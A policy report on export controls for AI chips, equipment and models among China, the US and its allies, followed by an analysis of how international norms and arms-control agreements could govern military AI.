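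China could also restrict exports of its own models. On 7 July Reuters reported that Beijing was considering such controls, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). In October the Chinese commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence, according to its answers to journalists, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. It would also restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). While the draft is pending, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

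The Chinese draft defines exports in almost the opposite way to the American order. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through an app or over the internet. For now, the draft protects open release. It exempts technology that is already public, which should include Kimi K3 despite its 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers who publish new models would get automatic licences, approved more or less on filing. MOFCOM also promises easier exports for capacity-building and technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so access to Chinese technology may come to depend partly on diplomatic ties.

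Officials who grant export licences automatically this year could start refusing them next year. They might do so if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese networks, or if Chinese developers took the lead and Beijing wanted to keep it. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of open weights and enough computing power to run them. A government that has stored Kimi K3 can use it for as long as its chips last, but within months it will want a better model, and Beijing may no longer allow one to be exported.

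## How allies coordinate export controls

An American ban on selling a machine to China is less effective if another country sells China an equivalent. The best chipmaking equipment comes mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, so American controls depend heavily on what the Dutch and Japanese governments decide. All three governments may want to slow China's chip industry, but each would prefer that the other two bear the economic cost.

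### What one holdout does to a ban

Suppose three countries each sell a rival $4 billion of equipment a year, or $12 billion in total. If all three stop, the rival gets nothing. If only two stop, and the third expands its factories enough to replace three-quarters of the missing $8 billion, the third country's sales rise to $10 billion. The two that stopped each lose $4 billion a year in sales, and the rival still gets five-sixths of what it bought before.

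Suppliers are more tempted to stay out of the ban as more countries learn to make the item. The table is based on the same $12 billion market and an assumed 90% chance that each supplier joins the ban, independently of the others.

| Number of suppliers | Normal sales of each | Sales of a lone holdout | Chance that all of a country's partners join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6 billion | $10.5 billion | 90% |
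| 3 | $4 billion | $10 billion | 81% |
| 6 | $2 billion | $9.5 billion | 59% |
| 12 | $1 billion | $9.25 billion | 31% |

A supplier that refuses to join an export ban less than doubles its sales if there are two suppliers, but multiplies them by nine if there are twelve. With more suppliers, a country that joins also has less reason to expect the ban to improve its security, because one holdout is enough to undermine it. Fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

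Suppliers are not interchangeable. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, so the Dutch government can keep them from China almost on its own. But Chinese firms already supply 40% of their home market for etching and thin-film equipment, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Those firms will not join a ban on China.

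### COCOM

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to keep strategic goods from Communist countries. It started work in Paris in January 1950 with seven members and later grew to include Japan and most of NATO. COCOM had no treaty, and in a 1979 study, *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. German officials told the office that COCOM would probably collapse if governments had to defend it in their parliaments.

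COCOM kept secret lists of munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as computers and jet engines. They embargoed the most sensitive items, limited the quantities of others, and allowed sales of the rest if the exporting country monitored how the buyer used them. The embargo list had 285 items in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 149 by 1976.

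A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government to request an exception. COCOM delegates considered these requests every week and had to agree unanimously, so any member could veto another's sale, though members seldom did. Of 1,087 requests in 1977, COCOM approved 836 and rejected 31. The United States had objected to 30 of the rejected requests. American companies were also the largest source of requests, because they led the world in computers. American officials often missed the deadline for answering other countries' requests, and some allies suspected them of delaying competitors on purpose.

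No member had a legal duty to obey a veto, but governments formally overrode COCOM only about a dozen times in 30 years. American money helps explain why they cooperated at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. In a 1951 law, the United States threatened to cut off aid to countries that broke the embargo, but it never did. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the threat was much weaker.

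COCOM survived anyway, partly because allies had their own uses for it. If China pressed Japan to sell ships or machinery with military value, Japanese officials could cite the COCOM list as a reason to refuse.

The most notorious breach of COCOM's controls gave the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. A spy ring in the US Navy had told the Soviet Union that American forces could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. In 1981 Soviet buyers arranged to get four of the machines from Toshiba Machine in Japan, with computer controls from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes how the sellers obtained their licences by declaring machines with two axes of movement, which COCOM allowed, for a civilian customer in Leningrad. The machines actually had nine axes, and some of the equipment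 went to a naval shipyard. Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing until 1985.

Toshiba and Kongsberg made a small profit on the sale, but the whole alliance bore the cost. The four machines were worth at most $20 million at catalogue prices. A Pentagon official estimated that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for the sale. That estimate may be far too high, since Japan disputed the American view of the damage and Soviet engineers were also improving submarines without foreign help. But even 1% of the lower figure would be more than twelve times the value of the machines.

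COCOM had about a dozen staff and no power to punish anyone, so the pressure came from Washington. As Bown (2023) recounts, members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol in July 1987, and lawmakers called for a ban on imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg. Toshiba risked losing billions of dollars in American sales. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, raised the maximum prison sentence for violations and planned to more than double its staff of 34 inspectors. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and proposed a stricter export law.

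### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

COCOM closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much looser. It has no target country, and Russia is a member. Members agree on control lists and exchange information, but the Arms Control Association notes that they cannot veto one another's exports. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that Wassenaar lacks a "no undercut" rule, so one member may make a sale that another has refused.

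Any of the Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members can veto a change to its control lists. Adding a technology can take up to three years, and by then the chips in question may be a generation or two old. Russia has sometimes obstructed updates. The other members cannot expel it, because Wassenaar has no procedure for expulsion and Russia could veto a new one. The arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updates on lasers, cameras and parachutes, among other things, but none on chips.

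When Russia vetoes a control, other members can still adopt it at home. In 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain and others added their own controls on advanced semiconductors, quantum computers or both. That September, BIS created a licence exception for 24 technologies, which lets exporters ship them without individual licences to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified for at least some of the technologies. The exception rewards countries for joining a control, as American aid once did, but it offers easier access to the technologies instead of money.

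In September 2026 the European Commission also added some chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips to the EU's common control list, subject to two months' scrutiny by member governments and the European Parliament, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update included "additional commitments" that EU members had accepted within Wassenaar, which probably means items that most Wassenaar countries supported but Russia did not. Because goods move freely inside the EU, without a common list a company could send an item that only the Netherlands controls to another member state and export it from there.

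### What the Dutch and Japanese rules left out

The most important parallel controls are Dutch and Japanese. After months of American pressure, Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print circuits with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. SMIC relies on machines of this kind. In 2024 the Netherlands extended its rule to two older models. Neither country's rule names China, which gives Beijing less of a pretext to retaliate.

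The American equipment controls began in October 2022, so Chinese buyers had most of a year to place orders in Japan and the Netherlands before those countries' own controls took effect. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to more than a third in 2024, partly because Chinese companies were stockpiling. It was still 27% in 2025, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

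The United States, the Netherlands and Japan never aligned their rules on servicing and parts. American toolmakers are barred from servicing machines in advanced Chinese plants, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The two companies' engineers work full-time inside the plants, calibrating machines and replacing worn parts. Some experts think China's most advanced machines would stop working within a year without these engineers.

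ChinaTalk is more doubtful that a servicing ban would work. Most of the engineers who service the machines are Chinese, and Chinese chipmakers could hire them. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers, although a Beijing company makes the lasers that lithography machines use up, and unauthorised suppliers copy other components. A ban would therefore do the most damage to lithography, where China has no good substitute for ASML's machines, and less to etching and deposition.

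Allied governments also have less legal room than Washington. The Netherlands and Japan can control items outside the Wassenaar list, as their 2023 rules show, although CSIS writes that they cannot. EU law lets a member state control unlisted goods on grounds of public security. Servicing is harder to control because EU rules restrict technical assistance mainly when it would help with weapons of mass destruction or a military under an arms embargo, which is difficult to establish for a repair at a commercial chip plant. A new joint regime for lithography would need legislation in both the Netherlands and Japan. The EU also has no equivalent of BIS, so each member state issues and enforces its own licences.

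### The threat in the MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), usually called the MATCH Act, is meant to close the remaining gaps by giving the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions. If they did not, BIS would have to control their companies' equipment itself, according to the advocacy group FDD Action's endorsement, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). BIS would use the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. ASML depends on such technology, including light sources from its own American subsidiary. A company that defied the rule could face fines, lose access to American technology or have its assets seized.

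Supporters see the bill as a matter of fairness. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* quotes a Republican sponsor complaining that American equipment controls are stronger than those of close allies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* argues that allies will act once the law requires Washington to carry out its threat. In the supplier example, this would make holding out more expensive than giving up the sales.

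A similar threat backfired in 1982, when President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union. West European governments told companies to continue, and Reagan dropped the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, the cases differ because Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years and the pipeline mattered more to Europe than one company's exports do. But one company's exports can matter a great deal to a small country. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

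The Dutch government was still resisting the proposed U.S. measure in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). It objects to American jurisdiction over Dutch companies because it believes countries should decide their own export controls. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the measure might be delayed until the following year. But the text of the annual defence bill released that night included it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news summary.

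### Country tiers and changes of course

Allies have also objected to American rules that treated them as customers. The Diffusion Rule put ten EU countries in its top tier and the other 17 in the second, which limited how many chips they could buy. Poland was in the second tier, although it spent a larger share of its economy on defence than any other NATO member. On the day the United States announced the rule, the European Commission protested that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits, because it was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The tiers also fitted badly with the EU's single market.

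The Trump administration scrapped the tiers, but its policy reversals created a different problem. Washington had asked the Netherlands and Japan to give up equipment sales to keep China from making advanced AI chips, then allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is better than any chip China could make. Dutch officials could reasonably question why ASML should lose business for a policy that Washington suspends when it wants a deal.

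There is little direct evidence that this has made allies less willing to bear costs, and the Dutch objection to the MATCH Act concerns jurisdiction, not the H200. The damage to routine cooperation is clearer. CSIS reports that BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar, cut back contact between its staff and foreign governments, and lost experts who negotiated earlier agreements. The MATCH Act could help in one respect by writing America's own equipment controls into law. Allies would then have less reason to fear that a president would trade those controls away after they had matched them.

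### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's main project with allies is Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains. According to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), seven countries signed the group's declaration in December 2025: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as signatories, while Particle News' *US and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* reports that they attended without signing. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, attended as a guest.

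India joined Pax Silica in early 2026. Ten more countries signed in June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and The National (2026) put the membership at 24. The European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that it had also signed for the EU.

Pax Silica members commit to joint projects, shared investment and safeguards for sensitive technology, across supply chains from minerals and energy to chips and software. These commitments don't create a common embargo list or a veto over exports, as COCOM had. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some commentators expected members to enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, whereas the State Department has consistently presented Pax Silica as an AI initiative. One early project is a shipping platform for members that send AI goods through Panama. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate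 declaration favouring growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

Pax Silica has grown so quickly partly because countries find it easier to join a group that offers investment than one that forbids sales. The holdout problem remains, because a member can sign the declaration and keep selling to China.

### Are common controls worth it for allies?

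The argument for common controls starts with the allies' own security. Japan is China's neighbor, and both Japan and the Netherlands rely on American protection, so they benefit too if chip controls slow China's military use of AI. A common rule also protects a country that has already stopped selling, because competitors can't take its customers. If the rule keeps Chinese toolmakers from learning from foreign machines, it may also delay the point at which they compete with ASML and Tokyo Electron worldwide.

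Export controls seem to be helping Chinese toolmakers in some parts of the industry. Their share of their home market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and CSIS attributes the rise largely to the controls. Most of the gain is probably in equipment for older kinds of chips. Domestic lithography machines still meet only about 1% of China's needs. Allies therefore have good reason to join a ban on advanced lithography machines, since China cannot replace them soon. The case for banning etching machines is much weaker, because Chinese firms can already supply the customers that foreign sellers would lose.

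Allies also face retaliation for decisions made in Washington. In September 2025 an American rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies helped prompt the Dutch government to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China retaliated against the company, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico. The United States later delayed its rule. South Korea is exposed in another way, because Samsung and SK Hynix depend on one-year waivers to import lithography machines for their memory plants in China.

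A servicing ban could hurt allied customers too. China's memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML's machines, and memory prices had already risen by about 90% in early 2026. If those companies produced less, data centres in Europe, Japan and the United States would probably pay more for memory.

*New Momentum, Old Problems*, a CSIS paper, concludes that the United States should sell China more technology to keep it dependent. This argument is unconvincing for lithography, because Beijing is trying to end its dependence anyway and would use the machines in the meantime. The paper's objection to imposing controls on allies is stronger. Under COCOM, the United States could block a French or Japanese sale, but it also needed French and Japanese consent for its own exceptions. The MATCH Act, by contrast, would give the Netherlands no say over the sale of H200s.

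## What shared norms can do when control is partial

Even well-coordinated export controls cannot take back the object detectors and open-weight models that other armies already have, so allies also need norms for how these systems are used. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) explains that a norm carries a moral judgment as well as an expectation, so governments praise those who follow it and disapprove of those who break it.

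### How a norm can change conduct

A rule that a human should confirm the target before an AI-guided weapon fires can help even though it takes no technology away from any army. If an armed drone strays across a border, an officer who believes that the other side's drones wait for human confirmation has less reason to shoot it down and risk a fight. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), a study published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes norms as a way for states to get some predictability in a very uncertain setting.

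A defence ministry that accepted the rule would also have to buy software that waits for confirmation, with a screen that shows the operator enough to make a real decision. Operators would then have to practise refusing bad targets. In the nineteenth century, the Red Cross similarly helped governments teach their soldiers the rules of the first Geneva Convention.

Misconduct is easier to recognise once governments have agreed on a rule. If a strike kills civilians, other governments can ask whether anybody confirmed the target, and a government with no good answer will struggle to defend the strike. Finnemore and Sikkink note that written rules also help governments coordinate their disapproval. After the 1991 Gulf War, existing norms against chemical and biological weapons helped governments organise sanctions on Iraq and intrusive inspections.

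A government that breaks a norm may suffer politically even if nobody can stop it. In the 1990s the United States kept explaining why it needed landmines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink treat those explanations as evidence that a norm against landmines existed, since otherwise American officials would have had nothing to justify. The United States kept the mines anyway, so the political damage was evidently too small to change its policy.

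### When expectations can change a decision

A simple example shows when a norm can work by changing what states expect. Two rival states each decide whether to restrain their use of a military AI system. The table gives one state's payoffs.

| | The other state restrains itself | The other state does not |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **It does not** | 3 | 2 |

If the other state will restrain itself with probability p, restraint has an expected payoff of 4p, and non-restraint has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3.

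A state that puts the probability at 50% expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from non-restraint, so it does not restrain itself. If a credible declaration by its rival raises the probability to 80%, the figures become 3.2 and 2.8, and it should now restrain itself, even though both states have the same weapons as before. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that Jervis applies to states in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. Hunters who trap a stag together all eat well, but each has to trust the others not to run off after a rabbit.

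If breaking restraint alone were worth 5 instead of 3, non-restraint would be worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and restraint would be better only if p were greater than 2. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, no declaration, however sincere, could make restraint the better choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by breaking restraint whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual non-restraint.

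In 1990 the economist Robert Aumann raised a good objection to relying on promises even in the stag hunt. A state that secretly plans to break its promise of restraint gets a payoff of 3 if its rival believes the promise and 2 if the rival does not. It will therefore make the same promise as an honest state, so the promise seems to carry no information.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this objection in an experiment with 252 people in Barcelona, most of them students, who played anonymously for small sums. In the version of the game with the same 2/3 threshold as the example, both players cooperated in 21% of rounds without messages. When one player could first send a non-binding note stating an intention, the figure rose to 84%. The notes hardly helped in a prisoner's dilemma, where 79% of them promised cooperation but players cooperated in only 10% of their choices.

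Timing also mattered. The notes had much less effect when senders had to choose their move before writing them. The subjects were students playing for a few dollars, so this is weak evidence about how military planners behave. But if governments are at all similar, a declaration is more useful while they are still deciding what to buy than after they have signed the contracts.

Governments can also change the payoffs. If a state would gain 5 by breaking restraint alone but lose 2 through sanctions and damaged alliances, its net gain is 3 and the threshold is back at 2/3. Better defences also lower the threshold, from 2/3 to 1/2 if they raise a state's payoff for being the only one to show restraint from 0 to 1. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* makes the general point that cooperation is more likely when states gain little by exploiting others and lose little by being exploited.

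The example distinguishes two kinds of failure that look alike from outside, although no government can put numbers like these on a real weapon. Better information may be all that states need if they mistrust each other, but those that expect a large advantage from cheating need a reason not to want that advantage.

### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages, each with its own actors and motives.

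| Stage | Who drives it | Why they act | How the norm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs | Empathy, altruism and belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | Governments that have already adopted the norm, international organisations and campaign networks | A wish for legitimacy, acceptance and esteem | Praise, criticism, diplomatic pressure and imitation |
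| Internalisation | Professions and bureaucracies | Habit; hardly anyone considers the alternative | Training and repetition |

The first stage often depends on a few stubborn people. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured doctors as spoils of war. This stage can also take decades. The first women's rights convention in the United States met in 1848, and more than eighty years passed before twenty countries had given women the vote. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, many with little pressure at home.

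Adoption speeds up at a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink say rarely occurs before a third of all states have adopted the norm. About 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Which states join also matters. France and Britain both made landmines, so their decision to support the ban in mid-1997 counted for more than support from a country that made none.

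Scholars can recognise a norm's tipping point afterwards but have no theory that predicts it, and many norms never reach one. The same activists who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, with much less success abroad. If sixty-five governments, a third of today's United Nations, agreed on a norm but none of them had advanced military AI, their agreement would do little to change how armies use it.

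Norms for military AI are still at the first stage. CIGI counted seven international initiatives by 2024, including NATO's AI principles, an American-led political declaration, the REAIM summits on military AI and talks at the United Nations. It found little agreement that could guide conduct, except that existing international law applies.

Campaigners for AI norms also have a harder case to make than opponents of landmines did. Norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the link between cause and effect is short. Opponents of landmines could show a photograph of a child who had stepped on one. If a targeting model misidentifies a van, responsibility is harder to assign because the strike involved a data set, a software company, an analyst and a pilot.

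### Lasers, submarines and landmines

States have tried to limit weapons for centuries, with mixed results. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, explains this record with two criteria, desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising states think it is. A limit is more feasible if it clearly defines what is forbidden, if armies can obey it in practice and check on each other, and if only a few states have to agree.

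| Weapon | Desirability of a limit | Feasibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasers meant to blind permanently | High: the injury seemed cruel, and armies had a substitute | High: one clear line | The ban has held |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | High in peacetime, low in war | Low: crews could not obey the rules safely | Restraint collapsed in both world wars |
| Anti-personnel landmines | High for most states, low for some with dangerous borders | Fairly high: a total ban with simple wording | Most members complied, but some later left |

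Armies gave up little under the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, because they may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and so have a similar effect in battle. CNAS admits that it is not obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed, but the rule is easy to understand. The ban also depends on what a laser is meant to do, so engineers cannot get around it by changing a technical detail.

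The submarine rules failed for practical reasons. They required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to ram or shell and had no room for the survivors. Germany abandoned restraint in 1917, and the United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. A rule that AI systems may advise but never decide could fail in the same way if a crew has four seconds to stop an incoming missile.

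The landmine treaty bans members from using anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. Its drafters put the awkward exceptions in the definitions, which kept the main rule simple. The treaty has no routine inspections, but members must report on the destruction of their stockpiles.

Legal status seems to have made little difference to whether states complied. Armies used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty against it, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement, has coordinated controls on chemical-weapon ingredients since 1985. CNAS argues that fear of retaliation does more than law to restrain armies in wartime. In the Second World War, Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas but did not use it against armies that could retaliate with gas. Being non-binding therefore does not make declarations on military AI worthless, but they will be weak wherever states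 cannot detect violations.

A ban on all military AI would not be clear enough. CNAS compares it to a promise in the late nineteenth century not to use industrialisation in war. States did manage to limit some products of industry, such as exploding bullets, and they might similarly agree to limit particular uses of AI. They could also base limits on features that inspectors can see. For example, a ban on all small armed drones would be easier to check than a ban on only the intelligent ones.

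### Detection and disclosure

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe explain why checking compliance is much harder for some technologies than for others. Almost every technology has some civilian use, so they compare technologies by how easily a state can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armies and the economy use the technology.

If the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, states need inspectors to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, inspectors checking one weapon will see much else, and the host will worry about spying. States can usually manage one of these problems, but the two together create what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone".

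| | Few uses | Woven through the military and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with limited inspections or none, as with warships |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | The dead zone, as with cyber weapons, modern drones and satellites |

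Rockets show how an arms agreement can depend on whether military and civilian versions of a technology can be told apart. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

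By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armies and companies depended on satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

Vaynman and Volpe checked their theory against 24 military technologies. Five were in the dead zone for at least part of their history, and states reached no agreement on four of them during that time. The exception was biological weapons, which have a treaty but no verification procedure. This evidence is useful but weaker than it sounds. One of the four failures is motor vehicles, and probably few governments ever wanted a treaty limiting those. Vaynman and Volpe also classified the technologies themselves,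 knowing how the negotiations had turned out.

AI was not among the 24, but they expect it to fall in the dead zone. A model that finds tanks has much the same code as one that finds fruit, and a government that opened its code to inspectors might reveal how its other weapons work. Their study leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it doesn't show that an agreement on large data centres would fail. An inspector could count the chips there but would have trouble finding out what they were calculating.

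Suspicion depends on the country as well as the technology. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that civilian technology looks more threatening when the state can direct private companies and when civilian and military industry are closely connected. Kot says this helps explain why Washington moved from restricting particular Chinese users to restricting the whole country. Kot acknowledges that this is a single case, but the argument also applies in reverse, since Chinese officials can see that American AI companies work for the Pentagon.

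For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour rather than possession. Other governments can then watch what an army does without inspecting its software, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

### What diffusion does to a norm

The condition for restraint in the two-state example becomes harder to meet as a technology spreads to more states. Suppose that a state benefits from restraint only if every other state also restrains itself, and that each does so independently. The state must then be more than two-thirds sure that all the others will comply.

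| Number of other states | Confidence needed in each one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 98% |

This exaggerates the problem, because a breach by one small army would seldom ruin a norm for everybody. But agreement does get harder as more governments are involved. The United States and the Soviet Union could make complicated nuclear agreements partly because only two governments had to be satisfied.

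Many users of AI are not governments. Armed groups may care little what diplomats think of them, and a threat to reply in kind means less to a group with no cities or power stations to defend. Companies pose a different problem. *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (Ploughshares Monitor, 2023) points out that civilian developers know their products could have military uses but do not design them with those uses in mind. A defence ministry can promise that its systems will behave in a certain way, then buy a component whose maker never tested it for that behaviour.

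Software also makes breaches hard to detect. An army could show inspectors a weapon that waits for human approval, then remove that requirement with an update after they leave. This would be far faster than building a new missile. CIGI adds that some systems can switch between modes with and without AI.

States can verify only some norms by watching behaviour. They can see how close an unmanned ship comes to their own, so they could enforce a rule about keeping a distance. But they usually can't see whether a person or software chose a target, because a strike looks the same from outside whether an officer studied the evidence for an hour or approved a recommendation in seconds. CIGI cites Israel's use of AI tools such as "Lavender" in Gaza, where outsiders have struggled to establish how far the software determined which targets the army attacked.

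### Do norms bind only the scrupulous?

Critics object that ruthless governments will gain an advantage by ignoring a norm that honest ones obey. CIGI describes a less obvious version of the problem, "norm signalling", in which a government endorses a norm for its reputation but changes nothing.

The landmine treaty is good evidence for the critics. Russia never joined it and used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave. They had kept the norm for years but no longer thought it was safe to keep it alone beside a neighbour that did not, which corresponds to the payoff of 0 in the example.

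A norm can be useful to the states that adopt it even if an enemy such as Russia rejects it. Allies who fight together benefit from a common rule because they have to know how each other's systems behave. If a Dutch officer sends target data to a Canadian battery, both need to know whether the Canadian software will fire automatically or wait for a person to approve.

Governments can also make their restraint conditional. Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the 1925 ban on using poison gas but declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. This protects an honest state from being the only one to comply. Such a condition works much better for gas, which soldiers notice at once, than for a change in software.

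The objection also fails when restraint benefits a state regardless of what its enemy does. An army that tests its targeting model thoroughly, for example, is less likely to shoot its own troops, even if the enemy skips testing. If the payoff for unilateral restraint is more than 2 in the original example, a state should choose restraint whatever it expects the other to do. A norm is still useful here because it spreads good practice to armies that have not yet learned it through an accident. But the critics are right that a declaration alone will not hold in the hardest cases, where a state could win a war by breaking the rule.

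## How allies agree norms for military AI

Allies who fight with one another's data and equipment can be blamed for one another's mistakes, which gives them a further reason to agree on rules for military AI. For example, a Norwegian radar may detect a vehicle, American software may label it a missile launcher, and a Dutch battery may fire at it. If the vehicle was a bus, the Dutch government would have to answer for a mistake its soldiers only partly caused.

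The Netherlands has been through something similar without AI. In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, relying largely on American intelligence. The explosives stored there detonated, wrecking the surrounding neighbourhood and killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government acknowledged its role only in 2019, and in 2025 a Dutch commission found that the Netherlands had depended too heavily on its allies' information.

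Under the international law of state responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act can also be responsible, so a government whose satellites feed an ally's targeting software has a legal reason to ask how the ally uses that software. The United States also faces a political risk, because it may be drawn into an escalation it did not choose if the autonomous system of an ally under its protection fires on an enemy, according to Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence*. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) adds that some coalition members will have no AI, and that governments are reluctant to share the sensitive data such systems need.

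### The main agreements

NATO has the most developed set of rules. In 2021 its members committed to six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. On responsibility, NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility". Governability means people can interact with a system appropriately, detect unintended behaviour and switch it off. NATO later applied the same principles to autonomous systems. They are a baseline for allies and do not override any national commitment.

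NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, after ChatGPT had made generative AI a priority. It released only a summary at the time (Breaking Defense, *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT*, 2024). According to NATO, allies want shared testing facilities, more standards and "measurable steps" to integrate AI into their forces, but the summary sets no comparable measure for using AI responsibly.

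Each ally nominates one member to a Data and AI Review Board, which is supposed to turn the principles into practice. Project leaders in NATO's own bodies must periodically assess whether they follow the principles, and must meet a certification standard once the board issues one. National armed forces may choose to use the board's toolkits. NATO also instructed the board not to put "unnecessary barriers" in the way of fast adoption. The board began work on the standard in February 2023, but NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), which lists milestones up to July 2026, does not list its completion.

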